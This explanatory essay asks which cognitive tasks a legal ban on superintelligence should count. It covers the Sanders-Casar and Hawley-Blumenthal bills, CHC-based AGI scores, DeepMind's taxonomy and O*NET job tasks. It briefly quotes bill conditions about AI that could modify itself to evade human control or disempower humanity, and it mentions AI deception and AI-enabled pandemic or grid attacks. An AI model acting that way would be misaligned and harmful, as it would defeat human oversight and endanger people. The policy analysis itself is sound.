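# Which cognitive tasks should a legal definition of superintelligence count?

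## What a law must specify before it can count cognitive tasks

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence that out-thinks people in general, not only at one task such as chess. In a much-quoted definition from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". That was clear enough to convey the idea, and nobody in 2014 had to apply it to a real machine. Since 2025, campaigners and legislators have proposed to prohibit superintelligence. A prohibition needs a more exact definition because somebody has to decide whether it covers a particular AI system.

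The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The statement, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. A paragraph of context above the call describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement doesn't list those tasks. This hardly matters for a petition, whose signatories only need to agree on a direction, but similar phrases have since appeared in bills.

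Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the U.S. Senate on September 29, 2025. To count as artificial superintelligence under their definition, a system must meet all three conditions: it must be able to work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, it must "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", and it must have at least the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control. Only the second condition requires counting domains or tasks. The senators give decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviors as examples, but these are so broad that they rule almost nothing in or out. The senators also use a broader phrase in the bill's opening declaration, where they write of AI approaching human level in "virtually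 all domains" rather than "most".

S. 2938 would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy, partly to help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. The bill would not use this definition to ban anything. It had not reached debate on the Senate floor by mid-2026, according to LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. The full text is on Sanders's Senate website. The bill did not yet have a number on the day it was introduced, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled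 Congress.

A system meets the bill's definition if it satisfies either of two conditions. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar describe the first as covering systems that have, or could easily be modified to have, capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and it doesn't require counting tasks.

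Press accounts of the first condition vary. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, links to the bill text and describes the condition as beating humans in "most domains or tasks". Cappelletti mentions only a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, without specifying a quantity. The difference may only be journalists' shorthand, but a system that matched people at 40 percent of tasks would arguably cover a broad range of them and would certainly not cover most.

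Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a person who violates or tries to circumvent the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* likens this term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which the sponsors do not define in their summary. A mistaken judgment about superintelligence could send an engineer to prison or let through a system that the sponsors want to stop, whereas under S. 2938 it would make a report to Congress inaccurate.

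(Since September 2026 the US administration has also used "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI, which is a different use of the word.)

### Where the phrases differ

Bostrom requires an intellect that *greatly exceeds* human performance, and the Future of Life Institute writes of AI that *significantly outperforms* all humans, but S. 2938 and the Sanders-Casar summary require only that AI *match* people. That much lower bar is odd because "superintelligence" ordinarily refers to something beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term for AI that could equal human reasoning. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman is right, whether the first limb covers a product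 already on sale depends largely on how wide "a broad range" is.

The statutory phrases also differ on the human comparator, the person or group whose performance the AI must beat. "All humans" suggests the best person alive at each task, while "human cognitive performance" could mean that of an average adult, a trained professional or a team. Choosing a comparator, deciding how large a margin to require and running a fair test are all difficult, but they concern the comparison on a single task. Even if everybody accepted the result for each task, lawmakers would still have to turn thousands of results into one yes or no, and the statutory phrases give the least help with that.

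Both bills set a precise threshold for training compute, but they use it to define a category other than superintelligence. S. 2938 applies its testing duties to systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Sanders-Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more, as Stan reports from the sponsors' section-by-section summary. A developer can calculate how much compute a system will use before training starts. The equivalent threshold for superintelligence would be a share of cognitive tasks, and neither bill's definition includes one.

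### A template for the count

Any definition of the "most tasks" kind has the same skeleton. It makes its claim over some collection of tasks, the *task set*, written here as $T$. For each task $t$ in the set, let $b_t$ be 1 if the system beats the human comparator and 0 if it does not. (Where the law is content with "match or exceed", a tie also scores 1.) Each task has a *weight* $w_t$, which is how much it counts towards the total, and the weights add up to 1. The system is superintelligent if

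$$\sum_{t \in T} w_t\, b_t \;\ge\; \theta$$

where $\theta$ is the *threshold share*, the weighted share of tasks that an AI must win before the law applies. The *verdict* is the finding that a given system is, or is not, superintelligent under the definition.

If a company announces that its model beats people at 80 percent of tasks, readers need to know which tasks make up the 100 percent. That total is the *denominator*. It can be the number of tasks, or their combined weight if some count more than others.

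A graded score between 0 and 1, such as the proportion of trials in which the system did better than the human comparator, can replace the all-or-nothing score $b_t$. The sum is then calculated in the same way.

In a hypothetical example, a system attempts five tasks. It wins a task if it beats the comparator in more than half of the trials.

| Task | Weight | Win (1) or not (0) | Weight × win | Share of trials won | Weight × share |
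|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a new theorem | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| Write a working program | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| Diagnose an illness from a case file | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.120 |
| Negotiate a lease | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| Manage a shop for a year | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.030 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.55** | | **0.460** |

The system scores 0.55 when wins are counted. That makes it superintelligent if the law says "most" and means anything above one half, but leaves it far short if the law says "essentially all" and means 0.95. Graded scoring lowers the same system's total to 0.46, because two of its three wins were fairly narrow, so it fails the "most" test as well. Whether 0.46 is enough for "a broad range" is unclear, since the phrase does not correspond to any particular number.

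### What the phrases leave open

The statutory phrases specify the threshold share more closely than any other part of the template. "Most" means at least one half, and "essentially all" and "virtually all" mean a share near 1. The phrases specify almost nothing about the other parts.

The largest gap is the task set. The word "cognitive" presumably excludes lifting boxes, but it is much less clear whether it covers surgery, driving or comforting a bereaved friend, which all mix thought with something else. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" filters out domains that interest nobody, which can be read as giving them a weight of zero, but a legislator would still have to decide whose interest counts.

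A law must also specify how finely to divide the tasks. Suppose a regulator avoids the problem of weights by counting every task once. In the example above, the system wins three tasks out of five, or 60 percent. If the regulator splits programming into designing, writing, testing and debugging, and the system wins all four, it wins six tasks out of eight, or 75 percent. If the regulator instead splits the shop into four tasks and the system loses them all, it wins three out of eight, or 37.5 percent. A "most tasks" law would cover the system under the first two lists but not the third. There is no natural place to stop dividing, because almost any task breaks down into smaller ones.

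Fixing the weights before dividing tasks solves part of this problem. If managing the shop keeps its weight of 0.30 however it is divided, nobody can inflate its importance by splitting it into more parts. Splitting it can still change the total. If the shop task is split into four parts worth 0.075 each, and the system is better than people at bookkeeping and ordering stock, the total rises from 0.55 to 0.70, because the system now gets credit for two parts of a task it had failed as a whole.

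Both American bills use the phrase "domains *or* tasks", so it is uncertain which unit to count. Suppose there are ten tasks, with six in software, two in law and two in medicine. A system that wins only the software tasks has won most of the tasks but just one of the three domains. A court might accept a majority by either count and find the condition met, or it might read the words as a loose pair meaning "generally". The drafters probably did not have a calculation in mind.

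Any count of tasks involves weights, because counting each task once gives them all equal weight. Proving a theorem then counts as much as finding a typing error if both are on the list. None of the phrases gives any guidance on how to weight tasks, apart from the hint in "of interest".

Finally, a law needs an *aggregation rule*, the method that turns many results into one figure. The template uses a weighted sum, which lets strong results on some tasks make up for weak results on others. A stricter rule would use only the lowest score, so the weights would no longer matter. If the score counts wins, the system in the example would fail this rule at any threshold above zero, because its lowest score is 0. The choice of tasks would matter more, because adding a single task that the AI is bad at could overturn the verdict. "Essentially all" falls between the two rules. It allows a few failures,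 but it is unclear whether it would allow a failure at something as important as learning a new job.

These choices matter when an AI system has an *uneven profile*, meaning it is far above humans at some tasks and below them at others, like the system in the table. If a system were better than people at everything or at nothing, every list of tasks would lead to the same verdict.

Legislators often use broad words and leave the details to others. The Sanders-Casar bill would create a federal department to enforce the ban, advised by a board of experts, and the department could presumably draw up a list of tasks. That is a fair defense of the drafting, but the department would still have to make every one of these choices before it could test its first system, and a company would want to know what it decided before starting to build.

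### Five ways to fill in the template

One proposal is to count the abilities that human intelligence tests measure, as described by Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), a three-level model of mental abilities that psychologists derived from correlations among test scores. Another is to count the tasks people do at work, drawn from an occupational database such as O*NET, in which the US Department of Labor records the tasks, activities and abilities each occupation involves. A third weights tasks by their economic value, so better-paid work counts for more. The most abstract proposal counts all possible tasks. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter do this in their universal intelligence measure, which averages an agent's performance over every computable task and gives simpler tasks more weight. The remaining option is to define superintelligence without a list of tasks, for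 example by the power to disempower humanity.

Supporters of these approaches disagree about whether the choice of list and weights determines the result in advance, since changing the weights alone could move the system in the table across a threshold. They also disagree about whether a list that is sensible when a legislature passes it can stay valid as AI systems and people's work change.

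## Counting the mental abilities that human intelligence tests measure

An intelligence test lasts an hour or two, so its makers must decide which mental abilities to sample and when two questions that look different measure the same ability. Most of them now work from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, a classification of mental abilities that a legislator could use as a ready-made task set.

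There is a good case for counting the broad abilities that intelligence tests measure, because the list is short enough to print in a statute and comes with a rule for when to stop dividing, which a bare list of tasks lacks. In the earlier example, splitting programming into four tasks changed the count. But splitting a vocabulary test into four shorter ones doesn't produce four abilities, because the people who do well on one part do well on the others.

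The list's age also helps, because psychologists drew it up to understand schoolchildren, recruits and patients, when no AI company or regulator had a stake in the result. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares rival definitions of AGI by how well each could serve as a public standard, and counts it in CHC's favor that its structure predates the argument about AI, so nobody can quietly narrow it now. Whoever adapts the tests and sets the weights still has plenty of discretion. Aguilera Briones also tested the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed under a performance-based definition but failed under the psychometric one.

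### How test scores become a list of abilities

The raw material is a table of correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the people who score high on one test also score high on another. Suppose a thousand people take four tests, with these results (the numbers are invented, and regular to keep the arithmetic easy):

| | Vocabulary | General knowledge | Matrix puzzles | Number series |
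|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| General knowledge | 0.64 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Matrix puzzles | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Number series | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, so people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. But vocabulary and general knowledge correlate much more strongly with each other than with the puzzles.

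Factor analysis is a search for a small number of unseen abilities, called factors, that would reproduce the table. Each test has a *loading* on a factor, written $\lambda$, which in this simple case is its correlation with that factor. If a single factor explained everything, the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their loadings, and this would have to hold:

$$r_{12}\, r_{34} = \lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3\lambda_4 = r_{13}\, r_{24}$$

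Here $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the first two tests, and so on. In the table, the left side is 0.64 × 0.64, or about 0.41, and the right side is 0.32 × 0.32, or about 0.10. Because the two sides aren't equal, one factor can't explain the correlations.

Two factors reproduce the table exactly if vocabulary and general knowledge each load 0.8 on one factor, the two puzzle tests each load 0.8 on the other, and the factors correlate at 0.5. Tests on the same factor then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and tests on different factors correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. The calculation doesn't name the factors, so a psychologist looks at what the tests on each have in common and calls one acquired knowledge and the other reasoning with unfamiliar material.

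Because the two factors are correlated, the analyst can apply factor analysis to them as well. A single general factor that correlates at about 0.71 with each would account for the 0.5 correlation between them.

CHC has the same shape. Narrow abilities, such as induction (working out a rule from examples) or memory span, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, are above them, and general intelligence, or *g*, is at the top. Much of the evidence comes from the psychologist John Carroll, who re-analyzed more than 460 sets of test scores in a 1993 book. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew with 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. Nearly all major IQ tests have adopted CHC over the past three decades, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure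 of AGI* (2025).

Factor analysis can only find abilities that somebody has written tests for. A battery with no music tests won't show a musical factor, but adding six would probably reveal one. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model has been well tested against a century of data, but it summarizes only the abilities that psychologists chose to measure.

### Ten domains at ten percent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns CHC into a score for AI systems. It defines AGI as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which corresponds to a score of 100 percent. It derives ten domains from the CHC broad abilities and weights each at 10 percent. The table gives one sample task for each domain and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

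| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
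| Long-term memory storage | Recall a short story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat pattern that cannot fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Say "hello" the moment a prompt ends | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

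(The paper gives GPT-5's total as 58 in some places and 57 in others. The difference is one point of working memory, which is 5 in the summary table and 4 in the detailed one.)

These results are from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points in general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the domains that are closest to school subjects and have the most training text.

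The ten points in each domain are split among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, and half marks for induction. It got no points for adaptation, which the graders test with a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning.

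The grading rules vary a good deal:

- For science, a system needs the top grade on American Advanced Placement exams, which high school students take for college credit. One subject earns 1 point, two earn 2, and further subjects earn nothing.
- For induction, the test is Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker picks the missing piece of a pattern. A system below the human median gets nothing, one between the median and the 90th percentile gets 1 point, and one at the 90th percentile or above gets 2. Graders give the puzzles once in words and once as pictures, using two sets that the authors keep private.
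- For long-term memory, graders open a new session, typically after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and switch off external tools such as web search.
- For speed, the system has to match the average well-educated adult, and any time it spends "thinking" counts against it.

The human standard therefore changes from item to item. It is a top exam candidate in science, someone at the 90th percentile in induction and an average educated person in speed. Few real people would meet every standard. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that a score of 100 represents a highly proficient individual who has mastered every dimension, which takes more than a college degree.

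Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and leave graders free to use the best tests available at the time. Passing a published benchmark is usually necessary but not sufficient, because a developer may have trained the system on similar questions. Leaving the choice of tests open should keep the list useful as tests change, but it also allows two careful graders to reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment was reasonable. A court that might send an engineer to prison for 20 years would need a more definite standard.

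### What they left out, added and weighted

The ten domains omit several CHC broad abilities: smell, touch, the sense of the body's own position, and most physical coordination, though moving a mouse pointer quickly still earns one point. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or motors. This is also a sensible way for a law to interpret "cognitive", although surgery and driving would then count only through the mental abilities they draw on.

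The list also includes some additions to CHC. Many items in the paper's appendix have a note naming the closest narrow ability in CHC, but the items for avoiding made-up facts (4 points), the quality of a synthesized voice (3) and theory of mind (2) do not. It is reasonable to ask these things of an AI system, but people chose them in 2025 with AI in mind, so the claim that the list predates the dispute is true for most of the score but not all of it.

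The equal weights are a choice too. Jolakoski and colleagues describe long-term storage and retrieval as a single broad ability in CHC, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues treat storage and retrieval as separate domains, which gives this kind of memory 20 percent of the total instead of 10. They warn that their weights are one of many possible configurations and that "more discretionary weighting schemes could be reasonable." They also warn against relying on the total. A system with 90 percent overall and nothing for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. (*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* recombines the domain scores with rules that penalize this sort of unevenness.)

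A statute has to classify a system as superintelligent or not, and a profile of scores does not do that by itself. For example, S. 2938 includes a "most domains or tasks" condition. If "most" means more than half of the weighted total, GPT-5 met that condition in 2025, even though it scored zero for remembering anything from one session to the next. If "most" means full marks in more than half of the domains, GPT-5 did not meet it, because it got full marks in only two of the ten. GPT-5 may well have failed the bill's other conditions, but the psychometric list does not by itself settle what the phrase means.

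### The dispute among psychologists

Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human cognition and refer readers to its critics for its limitations. Two of those critics, Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom, object to the theory in *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory* (2019). John Wasserman also criticizes it in *Deconstructing CHC*, published in the same journal issue.

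Much of the debate is about how distinct the broad abilities are. In the invented table above, the general factor, *g*, accounts for much of what the four tests share. Canivez has long argued that in real test batteries, too, *g* accounts for most of the reliable variation in scores and the broad abilities add little. He also argues that independent analyses often find fewer broad abilities than the test publishers report. Defenders reply that broad scores still carry useful information. McGrew and colleagues made that case in 2023 using network analysis, which maps the links between individual tests without assuming that a general factor causes them.

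McGrew also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* and helped write the Woodcock-Johnson III, a commercial test battery. He may still be right about CHC, but he is hardly a neutral judge of it. Psychologists keep revising the model, as Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) note in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, so a statute would have to name a version.

The dispute has little effect on how psychologists rank people. Human abilities are positively correlated, so most sensible sets of weights put people in roughly the same order. An AI system can have full marks in mathematics and none in memory, so its total depends heavily on the number of broad abilities and the weight of each. A mistake in CHC that does little harm when psychologists test schoolchildren could therefore change a legal verdict on whether an AI system is superintelligent.

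### Abilities that leave no trace

CHC factors come from differences between people. If everyone who takes a test gets every item right, the scores do not vary, so they cannot correlate with anything and no factor can appear. Test makers drop such items because they don't distinguish between people. Nearly every healthy adult can notice that somebody has walked into the room, or pick up a task again after an interruption. Factor analysis would not detect an ability that everyone had to exactly the same degree, however much people depended on it.

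CHC also leaves out abilities on which everybody would score zero, because tests of them would show no variation between people. For example, nobody can read a thousand books in an afternoon, or run ten thousand copies of themselves on one problem and pool the results. This is the more serious omission for a law about superintelligence, since abilities that no human has are a large part of what such a law is meant to cover.

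Defenders can answer the part about shared abilities fairly well. People differ at least a little in almost everything, including memory and attention, so the tests miss few important human abilities completely. Graders can also add items that nearly every adult would pass, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with the glass bottle. They report that AI systems could solve only about half of these often simple assessments, with large gaps in ordinary human abilities such as memory and vision. Easy items still don't measure abilities that people lack altogether.

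People who score well on reasoning puzzles tend to score well on many other tests, which is why a short test can be informative. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the same correlation need not hold for AI systems, and they weight abilities equally because of their "agnosticism" about which ones matter most in a machine. Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that CHC can organize the content of a test without showing that AI systems share the human pattern of correlations.

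Da Pelo and colleagues give an example of how similar scores can mislead. Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments, predicts human choices well. On a standard decision task, Da Pelo and colleagues got comparable results from other language models that had no such training and were given only a description of the task. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring from human-level results that a machine works as a human mind does.

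The defenders' best reply is that a ban can cover any system that does the things on the list, whether or not it does them in a human way. I think they are right that the mechanism doesn't matter, but they lose part of their original case, because the century of data shows only that we can learn a great deal about a *person's* wider abilities from a few dozen short tests. An AI system's results may show only that it can pass those tests, and a regulator would have to establish its other abilities separately.

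### Google DeepMind's alternative list

Besides correlations between test scores, studies of patients provide evidence about how the mind divides up. Some people with amnesia can learn a new skill and keep it without remembering the lessons, which suggests that memory for skills and memory for facts are separate, even if healthy people's scores on the two are correlated. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses such patient studies, laboratory experiments and brain imaging to build a different taxonomy.

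Their list also has ten headings, which differ from the CHC ones. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several faculties.

Burnell and colleagues include reading, writing and mathematics within other faculties instead of listing them separately. They would still measure speed, but they do not count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They list social cognition as its own faculty, which includes negotiation, persuasion and deception. Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across several domains and have no item for persuasion or deception, though a legislator worried about losing control of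 AI would presumably want to count both.

The two groups also disagree about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off web search for many tests, and think heavy reliance on it hides a weak memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools and give the human participants the same ones. The DeepMind approach seems better suited to a ban, since a system that looks everything up can be just as capable in practice as one that remembers.

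Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier efforts, including *A Definition of AGI*, for covering too little of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with people. They propose giving the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a high school education, then reporting the percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty. They publish no scores for real systems. Good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition were still missing, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build some.

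The DeepMind list lacks CHC's main political advantage because a company that sells AI systems created it to judge AI systems. Aguilera Briones argues that a criterion can be true even if its proposer profits from a particular verdict, but that this interest counts against using it as a public standard.

### Scores above the human range

A definition of superintelligence has to identify performance well beyond that of humans, but the hardest questions on tests built for humans are near the top of the human range. On Hendrycks and colleagues' score, GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics in 2025, and a system that proved theorems that no living mathematician could prove would get the same ten.

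Item response theory, a statistical method that places test-takers and questions on one scale, shows how much information disappears. In its simplest form, a test-taker of ability $a$ answers a question of difficulty $d$ correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}$$

On a test of 100 questions, all of difficulty 2, a test-taker with ability 2 gets about 50 right, one with ability 6 gets about 98, and one with ability 10 gets nearly all 100. The step from 6 to 10 is as large as the step from 2 to 6, but it adds only about two correct answers, and a couple of badly worded questions could hide the difference.

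Percentiles have the same limit. Burnell and colleagues say a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties can match almost anyone in the sample, but they caution that no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability. A system that narrowly beats the best participant and one that performs a thousand times better than that participant would both outperform 100 percent of the sample.

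How much this matters depends on the wording of the law. Neither scale can show that a system *significantly outperforms* all humans, as the Future of Life Institute's phrase requires. But a test with a human ceiling can show whether a system *matches* them, which is all the American bills require. The psychometric list therefore fits the bills better than it fits the idea of superintelligence behind them. Hendrycks and colleagues list superintelligence separately from AGI, use Bostrom's definition for it, and offer no way to measure it.

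Defenders could keep the ten domains and write harder questions. This would work for mathematics or programming, where a grader can check an answer that no human could have found. It is harder to imagine this working for general knowledge or musical judgment, where an answer is right because people agree on it. Harder questions would also be difficult to calibrate. Test makers estimate a question's difficulty from the share of people who solve it, and if nobody does, they can tell only that it is very hard. They could use results from AI systems instead, but the scale would then be based on how machines perform rather than on a century of research on people.

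Another option is for regulators to consider a system for the ban only once it scores 100 percent, but dangerous systems might never reach that score. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, and AI that can run sophisticated attacks on power grids or banks, could arrive before AGI. Either kind of system could fail the musical judgment items and remain legal under this rule.

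Those examples also depend on specialist know-how, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out of the score. They measure what well-educated people commonly can do, not the combined expertise of all of them, and they say that the result does not directly predict which work AI will automate. People have to acquire general abilities before expertise, so it is fair to assume that a capable graduate could learn a profession. A defender of the score might likewise argue that any AI system with the full set of abilities could learn a specialty. But GPT-5 acquired expertise first. It came out of training with a great deal of specialist knowledge and scored zero for storing anything new.

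## Counting job tasks from an occupational database

The ten-domain score leaves out specialist know-how, which makes up much of an occupational database. The August 2026 release of O*NET contains 18,838 descriptions of work tasks, each tied to an occupation. A legislator who wanted a ready-made set of tasks could cite a numbered release of the database in one clause of a bill.

The case for counting these tasks is largely practical. Anyone can download, copy and adapt the data for free, so a company and a regulator would work from the same data. The government has collected it continuously since 2001, long before AI developers had any stake in the contents. Outperforming people on one of these tasks is also easier to interpret than a high score on matrix puzzles. If a system prepares summaries of survey data better than survey researchers do, it is better than people at something employers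 pay for.

Agencies and courts are already familiar with government occupational databases, so a judge would not find it strange for a statute to refer to one. Disability claims in the US often depend on whether the claimant could do some other job, and officials have long looked up what jobs demand in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, O*NET's predecessor. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also runs a nationwide survey of job requirements at the request of the Social Security Administration, according to the Department of Labor (2026).

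### How the database is made

Most of the information about tasks comes from people who do the work. A survey contractor samples workplaces from a commercial list of about 18 million, asks each one which of up to ten target occupations it employs, and gives questionnaires to at most 20 of its workers. For occupations that are new, rare or hard to find this way, the contractor recruits experts, who need at least a year in the job and five years of doing, teaching or supervising it. According to O*NET's statement of its methods, the contractor now uses experts more often because fewer workplaces and workers respond.

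Data collection for an occupation is complete when at least 15 usable copies of each of three questionnaires have come back. All three ask the same questions about tasks, so at least 45 people normally rate the tasks of an occupation that the contractor surveys through workplaces.

Analysts draft the task statements, usually as a verb and an object, sometimes with a method or purpose. Workers then mark whether each task is relevant to their job, how important it is on a five-point scale, and how often they do it, from yearly or less to hourly or more. O*NET's *Task Statements*, the guide to this part of the database, defines a "core" task as one that at least 67 percent of respondents find relevant and that has an average importance of 3 or more. The rest are "supplemental".

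O*NET drops a task statement from its list if too few people find it relevant. *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records that this minimum rose from 10 to 25 percent with release 29.0. The change affected 466 statements in 228 occupations, on top of the 80 occupations that had new ratings in that release. A law that counted tasks would then have had a different denominator, even though the work hadn't changed.

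The same release notes describe a newer way of finding tasks, in which ChatGPT and human experts together identified new task statements about drone work for 55 occupations. These statements are a small part of the database so far, but a regulator might be uneasy about testing AI against a list that AI helped write.

The Department of Labor says it collects data on about 200 occupations a year. O*NET's *What's New* (2026) lists new task ratings for 205 occupations in the August 2026 release, which is consistent with that rate, but the four main releases before it had new ratings for only 78 to 90 occupations each. Covering all 923 occupations with task lists would take four and a half years at 205 a year and more than eleven at 80 a year. In June 2026, the department asked the public for ideas on modernizing the database, including its timeliness and level of detail (*Modernizing Federal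 Workforce Information Tools*, 2026).

### The same work at different levels

Tasks are the most specific level of a hierarchy. Analysts link most tasks to detailed work activities, which many occupations can share, and group those activities into intermediate and then generalized ones. The database also lists abilities, which analysts rate for each occupation.

| Unit | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
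| Task statement | 18,838 | Consult with clients to identify survey needs |
| Detailed work activity | 2,087 | Study scripts to determine project requirements |
| Intermediate work activity | 332 | Study details of artistic productions |
| Generalized work activity | 41 | Getting information |
| Occupation | 1,016 | Survey researchers |
| Ability | 52 | Deductive reasoning |

Any of these could be the unit in a law that refers to "domains or tasks". If every unit counts equally, one more win raises an AI system's share by about 0.005 percentage points when the unit is the task, and by 2.4 points when it is the generalized activity.

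The choice can also change the result for a single occupation. The table below gives shortened descriptions of seven core tasks of survey researchers. In this hypothetical example, an AI system beats people at three of them. The broader activities are also invented, and the official ones divide the work differently.

| Task | AI wins? | Broader activity |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct surveys and collect data | No | Gathering and analyzing data |
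| Present summaries and analyses of survey data | Yes | Gathering and analyzing data |
| Specify the details of survey projects | Yes | Planning and running projects |
| Plan and coordinate survey operations | No | Planning and running projects |
| Monitor survey progress and response rates | Yes | Planning and running projects |
| Consult with clients about their needs | No | Working with clients and colleagues |
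| Collaborate with other researchers | No | Working with clients and colleagues |

Counted by task, the system wins three out of seven, or 43 percent. To count by activity, the regulator needs a rule for activities in which the system wins some tasks and loses others:

- If one win is enough, the system wins two activities out of three, or 67 percent.
- If it must win more than half the tasks in an activity, it wins only planning and running projects, or 33 percent.
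- If it must win them all, it wins nothing.

The system is equally capable in every case, but if "most" means more than half, the law covers it only when the regulator counts activities and accepts a single win as enough.

Something similar has happened with real data. In January 2026 Anthropic published figures on which tasks people use its Claude models for. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, note that the figures cover 17.2 percent of tasks but roughly half of the detailed activities, because an activity counts as covered if any task linked to it is. These figures count tasks people use Claude for, but the arithmetic would be the same for tasks at which Claude beats people.

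The gap could easily have been wider. The current release has 24,087 links between tasks and detailed activities, or about 11.5 tasks per activity. If the tasks in Anthropic's data had been scattered at random, the share of activities with at least one of them would have been roughly

$$1 - (1 - 0.172)^{11.5} \approx 0.89$$

The real share was much lower, presumably because people use Claude for clusters of similar tasks and because some activities have few tasks linked to them.

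A regulator could adopt a clear rule by always counting tasks, the finest level available, but some task statements cover much more work than others. The full version of the first task in the example names seven ways to collect data, including interviews, focus groups and literature reviews. A system might be far better than people at reviewing literature and much worse at running a focus group, and the regulator would still have to enter a single yes or no for the whole task.

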